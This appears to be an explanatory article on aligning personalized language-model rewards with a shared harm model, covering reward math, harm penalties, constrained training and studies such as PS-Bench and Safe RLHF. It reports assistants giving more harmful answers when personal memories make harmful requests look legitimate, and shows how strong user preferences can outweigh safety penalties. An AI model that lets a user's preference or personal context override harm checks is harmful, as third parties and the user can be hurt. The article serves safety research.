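# Shared Harm Models as Hard Constraints on Personalized Rewards

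## Personal rewards and a shared harm model

Personalized alignment adapts a language model to the preferences of one user instead of an average user. Developers usually learn a *personal reward*, a score for how much that user likes a response, from the user's own choices between responses. They then train or steer the language model toward responses that score high. A *harm model* scores how harmful a response is, using the same scale for every user.

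The two scores can conflict, because people sometimes like responses that would hurt them or somebody else. A developer using both scores has to decide how to handle these conflicts, including whether a strong enough preference can ever outweigh the harm. Much of the answer follows from the mathematics that personalized systems inherit from standard, non-personalized preference training.

### From choices to a reward

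That ordinary way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses earn more reward.

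The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that a person who compares responses A and B picks A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

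To learn the scores, developers add a small final layer to a language model that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. For each pair in the data, they compute a loss, −log P(chosen over rejected), and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 lower.

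The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change any predicted choice. A reward learned this way therefore has no meaningful zero, and a developer can't tell from a reward of 2 alone whether a response is good or bad. The loss also never quite reaches zero. If a user always prefers one kind of response, a larger reward gap always fits the data slightly better, so the gap keeps growing until training stops and can become very large.

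### Training a policy on the reward

A language model can be viewed as a *policy*, π(y | x), that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model before training on the reward.

Training on the reward alone goes wrong quickly, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Lambert lists the symptoms of a policy that has drifted too far in pursuit of a learned score: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in an absurd answer. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The usual charge, which Lambert finds in most RLHF systems as of 2026, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows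 steeply when the policy favors responses that the reference model would almost never give. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving. The smaller β is, the further a reward can pull the policy.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into a single average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and divide them all by their sum, Z(x), so that they add up to one again. The quantity to minimize equals the KL divergence between π and this re-weighted distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy does not appear in Z(x), so training cannot change that part. A KL divergence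 is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is the re-weighted distribution itself:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

For any two responses, the odds of one against the other under the best policy are the odds under the reference model times exp(reward gap / β). Training only approaches this policy, because it uses samples and stops after a finite number of steps. The policy is still the target, including for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on choices between responses without a separate reward model.

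### One reward per user

Ordinary RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise. Developers merge everyone's choices, often by majority vote, and fit one reward to the result. A personalized system fits a reward r_u(x, y) for each user u. The rest of the method stays the same, so the best policy for user u is proportional to the reference model times exp(r_u/β).

Merging everyone's preferences into one reward model can serve people with unusual tastes badly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of learning preferences, some personal and some not, on three data sets. One data set simulates eight users, and the majority vote matched one user's choices only 33% of the time, worse than a coin flip. Training a separate model for each user captured this user's preferences, which the single merged model had missed.

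Few people will make the thousands of comparisons needed to train a separate reward model for each user, so most methods also draw on what users have in common. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by restricting how users' reward models can differ. Every user's model starts from the same parameters, and the personal change to a matrix of parameters has the form B × W_u. All users share the matrix B, which has only k columns, while each user u has their own W_u, which has k rows. B holds the few directions in which people's rewards tend to vary, and W_u records user u's position along them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters and k = 8, W_u has about 33,000 numbers to learn, compared with nearly 17 million for an unrestricted personal change.

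That saving also reduces the number of choices each user has to make. With an unrestricted change to a matrix of d₁ rows and d₂ columns, the number grows with d₁ × d₂. Liu and colleagues prove that with the shared matrix B, it grows with k × (d₁/N + d₂), where d₁ is divided by the number of users, N, because they all contribute to learning B. But if people's true rewards differ outside the k shared directions, some error will remain however much data there is. The bound for an individual user includes a term for that user's distance from those directions, so an unusual user may get a less accurate reward than a typical one.

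Liu and colleagues measured a modest gain when they predicted the choices of the five most active labelers in a collection of Reddit summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each. On new pairs, their best variant was right 74.65% of the time with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These summaries are a weak test of personalization, though. Dong and colleagues picked five labelers from the same data by the same rule and found that a majority vote already agreed with each of them 81% to 87% of the time. Since 5,373 comparisons is a lot to ask of anyone, it also matters how well personalization works with less data. In a separate experiment with 30 to 300 choices from a new simulated user, Dong and colleagues found that reusing the reward model of the most similar existing user barely beat the merged model. A method trained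 to infer preferences from small sets of examples came close to the accuracy of a model with 100,000 choices.

How well sharing works also depends on who the other users are. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyzes rewards that combine a shared description of each response with a personal list of weights. He proves that learning is fast exactly when the users, taken together, vary along every direction that could change which response is best for some user. If no user's weights have a component along one of these directions, the users' choices carry no information about it, and a learner keeps making mistakes there for much longer. Kang also notes that the evidence for personalization is mixed, and that some studies find an impersonal reward predicts choices at least as well as a personal one.

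### Why harm gets its own model

A separate harm model makes the system more complex, but a personal reward can't reliably penalize harm on its own because it is learned from one user's choices. Most people dislike most harmful responses, but a user who asks how to cheat on taxes will choose the answer that explains it, and the people harmed by the cheating don't take part in those comparisons.

One person's few dozen or few hundred choices will also contain few harmful responses, perhaps none, so the scores r_u gives such responses are mostly guesses carried over from other topics. And because a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero, it has no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable responses. A harm model c, often called a *cost model*, needs such a threshold. It learns to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero from many labelers who judge harm separately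 from quality. A drawback of using one c for everybody is that it applies a single judgment to cases on which reasonable people disagree.

Training a reward model on one user's choices can make it worse at judging safety. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that its developers had already optimized for safety and reasoning, and trained it further on the choices of single users. They then evaluated it on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. After training on two of the three data sets, scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss they call a "personalization tax". After training on the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agree, the scores barely changed.

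Both data sets that showed the loss are synthetic, so its exact size means little for real users. The result is still worrying because the reward model got worse at recognizing harm even on one data set where the users' differences have nothing to do with harm. Those simulated users differ in how much expertise they assume, how much detail they want and what style they like.

### Harmless memories, more harmful answers

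Personalization can weaken safety even without a trained reward. Many assistants personalize by storing facts about a user and inserting the relevant ones into the prompt. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a test of how this affects an assistant's answers to harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues gave assistants the conversation histories of ten fictional people, which covered ordinary topics such as hobbies, work, routines and plans. They sent 750 harmful requests, mostly from existing safety tests, in eight categories that include self-harm, hate speech, financial crime and medical advice. Each request went to an assistant that could retrieve three stored memories and to an otherwise identical assistant without memory. They repeated this for five memory systems and five language models. An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if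 it accepted the request's premise, followed the instruction and supplied details someone could act on. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 responses.

The table gives the harm rate, the share of these requests that received a harmful response. The third column gives the range across the five memory systems.

| Language model | Without memory | With memory | Relative increase |
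|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 138–244% |

The average harm rate rose in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues call this failure *intent legitimation*, in which a harmless personal detail makes a harmful request look reasonable. Their follow-up experiments fit that explanation. When they added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, the harm rate rose mainly for requests related to that theme. They also wrote 1,986 harmful requests that mention details of a person's life. An assistant without memory handled these about as well as the standard ones, while an assistant with memory did much worse. The harm rate rose most for a fictional user who had lost close family and friends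 and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

Applying the same rule to every user recovered much of the loss. The assistant first looked for memories that might excuse the request, then added a reminder to itself not to use personal information as a justification. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the harm rate by about 27% on average across three memory systems, but one of them became noticeably worse at using its memories for ordinary questions.

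PS-Bench tests models with memories in the prompt and does not train a policy on a personal reward, so its percentages do not carry over to such training. The models it tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Still, its results make it hard to assume that personalization is safe whenever the personal information is benign.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight before a wedding, and only two responses are possible. Response S suggests a moderate plan and gets a harm score of −1. Response H recommends a dangerous crash diet and gets a harm score of +1. The reference model gives each response half the time, and β = 1.

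Ana's reward for H exceeds her reward for S by 0.5, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks H about 62% of the time. Ben's reward for H exceeds his reward for S by 6, so he picks H about 99.8% of the time.

Because the reference model is indifferent and β is 1, the best policy for each of them reproduces these figures. Ana's assistant recommends the crash diet 62% of the time and Ben's does so 99.8% of the time. A larger β would hold the assistants closer to the reference model, but Ben's would still recommend the diet 95% of the time at β = 2. The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. A policy that always gives H has the largest possible KL divergence from an even split, log 2 or about 0.69, while switching to it raises Ben's average reward by 3. The reward gap has no upper limit, so a large enough gap always outweighs the penalty.

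So far, neither assistant's training has used the harm scores. A developer can include them in three ways. With a *harm penalty*, the developer subtracts a fixed multiple of c from the personal reward and trains on the difference as before. With a *harm limit*, the developer allows only policies whose average harm score is at most a stated number d. With a *veto*, the developer rules out every response that the harm model flags, however high its reward.

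## How a strong preference outweighs a harm penalty

Of the three ways to use the harm scores, a harm penalty changes training the least. It only changes the reward, from r_u(x, y) to r_u(x, y) − λ × c(x, y), where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. This lowers the reward for a harmful response, but that reward can still be higher than a safe response's if the user prefers the harmful one strongly enough.

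### The exchange rate between liking and harm

The exact solution for training on a reward also holds for the new score:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r_u(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

Take a harmful response H and a safe response S to the same prompt, and divide the probability of H by the probability of S. Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both. The logarithm of what remains is the log-odds of H over S:

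log-odds = (reward gap − λ × harm gap) / β + reference log-odds

The reward gap is r_u(H) − r_u(S), the harm gap is c(H) − c(S), and the reference log-odds are log(π_ref(H) / π_ref(S)). *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a simpler harm label that is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one.

Each extra point of harm lowers H's reward by λ points, whoever the user is. If the reward gap exceeds λ × harm gap, training makes H more likely than it was under the reference model. Changing β doesn't affect this condition, only how far the odds move.

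In the wedding example the harm gap is 1 − (−1) = 2, so a penalty with λ = 1 lowers the crash diet's reward by 2 points relative to the alternative. Ana's reward gap falls from 0.5 to −1.5, and her assistant recommends the diet 18% of the time instead of 62%. Ben's gap falls from 6 to 4, and his assistant still recommends it 98% of the time. The penalty divides both users' odds by e², or about 7.4, but Ben's odds were about 400 to 1, so they remain high.

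The table gives the harm rate for each of them as λ rises, with β = 1 and an indifferent reference model.

| λ | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 18% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 5.3 | 0.004% | 1% |

A harm rate of 1% requires λ of about 2.5 for Ana and 5.3 for Ben. A user with a gap of 20 would need λ above 12. A user's preference could therefore outweigh any λ the developer chooses, unless something limits the size of the gap.

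A safer reference model makes H less likely, but strong personalization can outweigh this effect. Suppose earlier safety training has reduced the reference model's rate of H to 1%, or log-odds of −4.6. With λ = 1 and β = 1, Ben's assistant recommends the diet 36% of the time. If the developer halves β to strengthen personalization, Ben's net advantage for H doubles from 4 to 8 while the reference log-odds stay at −4.6, and the rate rises to 97%.

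### Where large reward gaps come from

A gap of 6 means that Ben would pick H about 403 times out of 404. Fitting a gap this large doesn't require 404 answers about crash diets, because the fitted gap keeps growing for any user who always picks H. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the example of five wins out of five, where the best-fitting win probability is exactly 1 and the fitted gap is infinite.

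In a neural reward model, the gap stays finite because training ends and because the network can't adjust each gap separately. Its size therefore depends partly on the training schedule. In the simplest case, with a single adjustable gap and plain gradient descent, the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. In the wedding example, λ would have to rise by 1.15 to offset that increase, even though Ben's tastes haven't changed.

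Statisticians commonly keep such gaps finite by adding invented data. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives each item two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. A simplified version for two responses adds one invented choice of H and one of S to each user's record. A user who picks H in all n real comparisons then gets a gap of log(n + 1), which is 1.8 for five choices, 3.0 for twenty and 5.3 for two hundred. The gap is finite, but it depends on how much a person has used the system. With λ = 1, seven consistent choices are enough to outweigh the penalty on the crash diet.

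A Bradley-Terry gap is not a reliable measure of how strongly a person feels, because the model infers it from how often the person makes a choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People will choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the model assigns both improvements the same importance. Ben's gap of 6 may therefore reflect a mild but consistent preference.

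Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method using only such choices can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because the data don't show how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. They instead ask people how much they would pay to get the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts from five labelers. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, and labeling took roughly 6–10% longer.

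Asking users how much they would pay for a response would give λ a unit, dollars per point of harm, and would stop a weak but steady preference from looking like a strong one. But a user's preference for the crash diet could still outweigh the penalty if they would pay a great deal for it, and anyone else hurt by a response would not be asked.

Personal rewards are especially exposed to these problems because each is learned from few choices by one person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, found that rewards fitted to different users had vastly different scales. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for learning personal rewards, warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences. The mitigations it lists include a shared safety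 model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs.

The harm model c is also a learned score with an arbitrary scale, but that matters less here. One λ can correct for the scale of c because c is the same for every user, but it can't correct for reward scales that differ between users.

### Putting users on one scale

An obvious response is to normalize each user's rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Developers already normalize rewards when they combine different kinds. *SafeCRS* (2026), a system for recommending films and games that respects personal sensitivities, normalizes its relevance and safety rewards separately before adding them.

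Normalizing makes the typical size of a reward equal across users, which can make the problem worse. Suppose Ana cares little about most things, so her rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by it turns her gap of 0.5 into 5, and with λ = 1 her assistant now recommends the crash diet 95% of the time. Ben feels strongly about everything and has a standard deviation of 3, so his gap shrinks to 2 and his assistant's rate falls to 50%. Normalizing also doesn't remove outliers. In a set of 1,000 scores with a standard deviation of 1, a single score can lie almost 32 above the mean, so a user with ordinary preferences on most topics can still have an extreme one on dieting.

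Bounding the reward limits the effect of extreme preferences. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward for a response with the average probability that the user would prefer it to each response in a set, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the set contains only S and H, Ben's gap of 6 becomes 0.50 and Ana's gap of 0.5 becomes 0.12. At λ = 1 the harm rates are 18% for Ben and 13% for Ana, and no preference, however strong, can raise the rate above 18%.

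Bounding rewards also weakens harmless preferences. Suppose Ben also wants metric units, with a reward gap of 6. He gets them 99.8% of the time with raw rewards, but only 62% of the time with bounded ones. The developer can restore the old figure by cutting β to about 0.08, which also strengthens the effect of the penalty, so the assistant almost never gives the crash diet. But a borderline response with a harm gap of 0.2 then has a penalty of only 0.2 against a reward gap of 0.5, and the assistant gives it 97% of the time. Bounding is still the most useful of these replies, because it lets a developer calculate a sufficient penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no preference can outweigh the penalty once λ × harm gap reaches 1. The developer has to decide the smallest harm gap that should count, and for a gap of 0.2, λ must be at least 5.

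Bounding also shrinks the differences between strong preferences. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a bounded reward of this kind, based on the gap between a response's score and those of reference answers. The reward flattens toward one as the gap grows. Gaps of 3 and 6 become 0.953 and 0.998, so the reward gives little incentive to move from a response the user likes to one the user likes much more.

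Clipping, which caps every gap at a chosen maximum, has the same weakness to a greater degree because it makes all gaps beyond the maximum equal. The maximum also has to be below λ × harm gap for the harm penalty to outweigh the preference. If the developer clips Ben's gap at 3 and keeps λ = 1, his assistant still recommends the diet 73% of the time.

Poddar and colleagues report that their bounded rewards improved the training of agents with many different goals in simulated control tasks. In their language experiments, they measured how well the method predicts choices but did not train a language model on the rewards.

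### Raising the penalty

A developer could instead leave the rewards alone and raise λ until the penalty outweighs even the most extreme user's preference. Nguyen and colleagues point out that any penalty larger than the gap in helpfulness makes the safe response score higher. They assume that this gap is bounded. A developer can at least measure the gap for one shared reward, but each new user's personal reward brings new gaps.

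Large penalties can also cause problems in training. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on a public data set of safety preferences, with penalties from 5 to 50 on each unsafe response. Small penalties barely improved safety, and a penalty of 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upward the share of safe responses dropped, though under the formula it should keep rising. The formula describes the best possible policy, which training with very large penalties didn't reach. The penalty in their loss sits inside an exponential, which explodes or vanishes when the penalty is large. *CSPO* (2026) gives a similar account for reinforcement learning in general, where large coefficients can make the training signal noisier and the resulting behavior too cautious.

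The range of workable penalties can be narrow. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots on scores for clinical skill, tuned only the safety penalty coefficient. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often destabilized training, while 0.1 worked. A good value can be 0.1 in one system and 30 in another because the effect of λ depends on its size relative to the rewards. In a personalized system, the size of the rewards differs from user to user.

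A high λ also discourages useful answers that are only slightly risky. Suppose a doctor has put a patient on a supervised fast, and the patient prefers a frank answer about the fast to a vaguer one, with a reward gap of 2. The harm model scores the frank answer as 0.5 more harmful. The assistant gives the frank answer 82% of the time at λ = 1, but 34% of the time at λ = 5.3, the value needed for Ben.

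A penalty on the raw score c also causes a problem among safe responses, because it keeps rewarding a response as its score falls further below zero. If a flat refusal scores −3 and the moderate diet plan scores −1, then λ = 5.3 gives the refusal an advantage of 10.6, so even a user who strongly prefers the plan will mostly get refusals. Nguyen and colleagues' label avoids this because it gives every safe response the same score of 0.

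They also found a way to get some of the effect of a large penalty without its instability. They swap the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair when only the preferred one is unsafe, discard pairs in which both are unsafe, and then train with a moderate penalty. Applied to Ben, this would record his choice of the crash diet as a choice of the moderate plan. But the method can only change comparisons a developer already has, and few of one person's choices involve harm. Safe RLHF, a widely used constrained method, adjusts λ during training instead of fixing it beforehand.

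### When safety is mixed into users' choices

So far c has come from labelers who judge harm separately. It would be cheaper to extract what users agree on from their ordinary choices. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies this possibility, states precisely when a penalty is large enough, and provides the most direct test of adding rewards together.

They assume that each user's reward for taking action a in state s has two parts:

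r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

The letter z stands for whatever is particular to the user, such as a goal. The shared part of the reward is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. Users judge *trajectories*, sequences of L steps, by their total reward. For a language model, a whole response can count as a one-step trajectory.

Their first theorem says how large K must be for everyone to agree on safety. If M is the largest absolute value that any user's personal reward takes in a single step, the condition is

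K > 2 × L × M

The personal part of a trajectory's total lies between −L × M and L × M, so personal taste can favor one trajectory over another by at most 2LM. An unsafe trajectory loses at least K. If K > 2LM, every user therefore prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a single reward model fitted to unlimited choices from the whole crowd also ranks safe above unsafe. For Ben, with rewards of 3 for H and −3 for S, the condition is K > 6, which is his reward gap. The theorem needs M to be finite because no value of K satisfies the condition if personal rewards are unbounded.

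The required penalty K also grows with the number of steps being compared. In one of Lin and Brown's tasks, the personal reward is at most 1 per step and users compare 64-step segments, so the theorem would require K above 128. They used K = 10 because larger penalties severely limited the agents' exploration. The theorem's condition is sufficient for the worst case, and agents can be safe without meeting it, but its guarantee doesn't cover these experiments.

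The second theorem concerns everything else that the fitted reward picks up. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to a mixed crowd ranks trajectories by how often they win against all the others, averaged over users. Lin and Brown show that a large enough group decides this ranking alone. Let T be the number of trajectories. For every pair on which users disagree, count the trajectories that group k ranks strictly between the two, and let N be the smallest such count. If group k supplies a share p of the data with

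p > (T − 1) / (N + T)

then the fitted reward ranks all trajectories exactly as group k does. In the proof, group k's choices give its favorite in a pair an advantage of at least 1 + N wins, while the others can take away at most T − 1. Group k therefore prevails if p × (1 + N) > (1 − p) × (T − 1), which rearranges to the condition. With 100 trajectories the threshold is 99% if N = 0 and 66% if N = 50. It never falls below one half.

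A harm penalty learned from ordinary choices also includes the majority's tastes, so raising the weight on safety raises the weight on those tastes too. Lin and Brown fitted a reward to crowds in which one kind of user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Safe trajectories scored higher than unsafe ones, as the first theorem predicts, and trajectories that suited the majority scored higher than those that suited the minority.

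### Six control tasks and a language test

Lin and Brown then gave an agent a new task with its own reward, r_new, which ignores safety. This reward plays the part of a personal reward, and the reward r̂ fitted to the crowd's choices supplies the safety signal. They trained the agent on the weighted sum

(1 − ω) × r_new + ω × r̂

which amounts to adding r̂ to r_new with a weight of ω / (1 − ω). As ω goes from 0.1 to 0.9, that weight goes from 0.11 to 9.

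The six tasks are simulations. In three, a ball has to reach a target, run at a set speed or move in a circle without entering forbidden areas. In the other three, robots have to move in a given direction without breaking a speed limit. Formulas standing in for users generate all the choices. Lin and Brown scale the task reward so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained with the true safety signal gets 1, and the safety cost so that an agent trained only on the task reward gets 1. The table gives averages over the six tasks for a crowd in which all users supply equal amounts of data.

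| Training method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum, ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus a reward fitted to safety-only choices | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Composed behaviors, two variants | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At ω = 0.5 the weighted sum avoided most violations but lost a good deal of reward. Averaged over the ten values of ω from 0.1 to 1.0, the sum had a reward of 1.07 and a cost of 0.35. When one kind of user supplied most of the data, the reward fell to 0.93 and the cost rose to 0.45. With a low weight on r̂ the agents broke the safety rules in many tasks, and with a high weight they were safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goals. These averages include weights that a developer would reject after a trial run, so they reflect how much the results depend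 on tuning more than the best result tuning could achieve. In the running and circling tasks, ω = 0.5 gave no violations and slightly more reward than composed behaviors.

The scale problem also occurred here. The fitted reward was often much larger than the task reward, so Lin and Brown discouraged large outputs during fitting and then normalized r̂ over the whole data set. The results were still sensitive to ω after both corrections.

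The third row of the table supports harm penalties. When the safety signal came from choices about safety alone, adding it to the task reward worked about as well as knowing the true signal. A separate harm model therefore solves the problem of the majority's tastes. But these experiments don't test it against an extreme user, because every task reward is a fixed formula of moderate size, and none was fitted to a person who always makes the same choice.

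The language test is much smaller. It has one request, to talk about a kind of pet, and the agent picks between two answers about birds, dogs or cats. In each safe-against-harmful comparison, one answer has a harmful statement added to the end. One simulated user, who supplies 80% of the 5,000 comparisons, ranks the three animals in one order, and the other user ranks them in the reverse order. Both always prefer a safe answer to a harmful one. The agent then has to follow two rankings that neither user holds, with a reward that ignores harm.

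With no safety signal, the agent earned a reward of 0.95 and picked a harmful answer in 24% of the tests. The weighted sum with ω = 0.25 earned 0.94 and picked a harmful answer in 22%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Only half the test pairs contain a harmful answer, and it should be the higher-ranked one about half the time, so an agent that ignores harm entirely would pick a harmful answer in about 25% of the tests, close to the rate for ω = 0.25. With ω = 0.75, the weighted sum avoided harm but earned much less reward than composed behaviors because of the majority's ranking.

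### Composing safe behaviors instead of adding rewards

Lin and Brown train two policies in sequence instead of adding the rewards. An encoder network reads sixteen choices by one user and summarizes them as a short list of numbers that represents what this kind of user wants. A low-level policy learns to behave as such a user would like. Because every user in the crowd avoids unsafe actions, each behavior the policy learns should avoid them too. The developer then freezes the low-level policy and trains a high-level policy on the new task reward alone. At each step, the high-level policy can only choose among the learned behaviors.

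In the language test, suppose one user ranks the animals A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and the new task calls for B, A, C. The agent can use the second user's ranking to choose between A and B and the first user's ranking for the other pairs. Whichever ranking it uses, it picks the safe answer over the harmful one. Composed behaviors had a safety cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.75 in this test.

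Lin and Brown prove that the combined policy is safe if every low-level behavior is the best one for its kind of user. If the behaviors fall short of the best by at most δ in total reward, and the agent uses at most m of them in a trajectory, the expected number of violations is at most m × δ / K. The size of the new task reward doesn't appear in this bound. A larger reward changes which behaviors the agent chooses, but it can't make an unsafe action available.

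In the six control tasks, composed behaviors earned 7% to 8% less reward than an agent with the true safety signal, and about 11% less than the agent that added a reward fitted to safety-only choices. In the language test, reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75. That is the most an agent can earn there without ever picking a harmful answer, because the higher-ranked answer is harmful in about a quarter of the tests.

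Composition also depends heavily on data quality. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the choices at random, safety got worse while the task reward hardly changed, so a developer watching only the task reward would miss the problem. Safety also got worse when the encoder read fewer choices at a time. It then tended to capture single comparisons instead of kinds of users, and if both options in a comparison were unsafe, the less unsafe one could be mistaken for something users want. People who personalize an assistant with only a few choices would run into this problem.

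The method can only combine behaviors that the crowd's choices already cover, and it assumes that all users agree on what is unsafe. Lin and Brown sketch an extension for users who tolerate different amounts of harm, but didn't test it. Formulas generated all the choices in their experiments, so the results don't show whether real people's choices contain a safety consensus clear enough to extract.

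## How constrained training adjusts the harm penalty

With a harm penalty, the developer fixes λ before training and finds out afterwards how harmful the model is. Constrained training reverses this order. The developer chooses a harm limit d, and training looks for the λ that meets it. The problem is to find the policy that maximizes

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from π_ref), subject to (average harm score) ≤ d

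Both averages are over prompts and the policy's responses. Harmful responses score above zero, so d = 0 is a natural starting point, and a negative d is stricter.

### From a limit to a multiplier

The usual way to solve such a problem puts the limit into the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = (average reward) − β × (KL divergence) − λ × (average harm − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose the developer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the last bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. A developer who maximizes L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

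In practice it is easier to choose λ first and then find the best policy for it. The two orders give the same answer if some policy keeps average harm strictly below d, a requirement known as Slater's condition. A model that refuses every harmful request usually meets this condition. For a given λ, the term λ × d doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the same as under a fixed harm penalty of λ.

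The only unknown left is a single number, λ. Training finds it by repeating three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the reward r − λc, with the usual KL penalty.
2. Sample responses from the new policy and average their harm scores.
3. Replace λ by λ + α × (average harm − d), or by zero if the result is negative. The step size α is a small positive number.

If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket in step 3 is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty on harm in the next round. If there is slack, λ falls and the policy can gain more reward. The adjustment always pushes harm toward the limit. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) derives how fast a constrained score changes with its multiplier. Applied to harm, the result is that average harm falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the harm scores within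 each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

Ben's crash diet shows how the penalty adjusts. Suppose the developer accepts a harm rate of 5%. This means an average harm score of −0.9, because the harmful response scores +1 and the other scores −1. In the table, λ starts at 0, α is 1, and step 1 is assumed to find the exact best policy each time.

| Update | λ | Harm rate | Average harm |
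|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 23% | −0.54 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 13% | −0.75 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 10% | −0.81 |
| Solution | 4.47 | 5% | −0.90 |

The steps in λ shrink as the policy nears the limit. Average harm can exceed this limit by as much as 1.9 but can never fall more than 0.1 below it, so λ can rise much faster than it can fall. If λ overshoots to 6, the next update lowers it by less than 0.1, and for many updates the assistant stays more cautious than the developer asked.

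### What the multiplier means at the solution

If the best policy already meets the limit without any penalty, λ ends at zero. Otherwise average harm ends exactly at the limit d, and loosening d by a small amount raises the best achievable objective by λ times that amount. For Ben, moving the limit from −0.90 to −0.89 would add about 0.045 reward points.

Constrained training produces the same final policy as a fixed penalty of 4.47, so it doesn't forbid the crash diet. A stronger preference widens the reward gap, which leads to more harm under a fixed penalty but to a larger λ under a limit. If Ben's gap were 20 instead of 6, λ would end near 11.5 and the harm rate would still be 5%, provided that training sets λ for him alone. The limit applies only to the average harm rate, so a policy can meet it and still answer some prompts harmfully.

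### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two can conflict. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and a labeler who can give only one overall preference has to decide how to weigh the two. The crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

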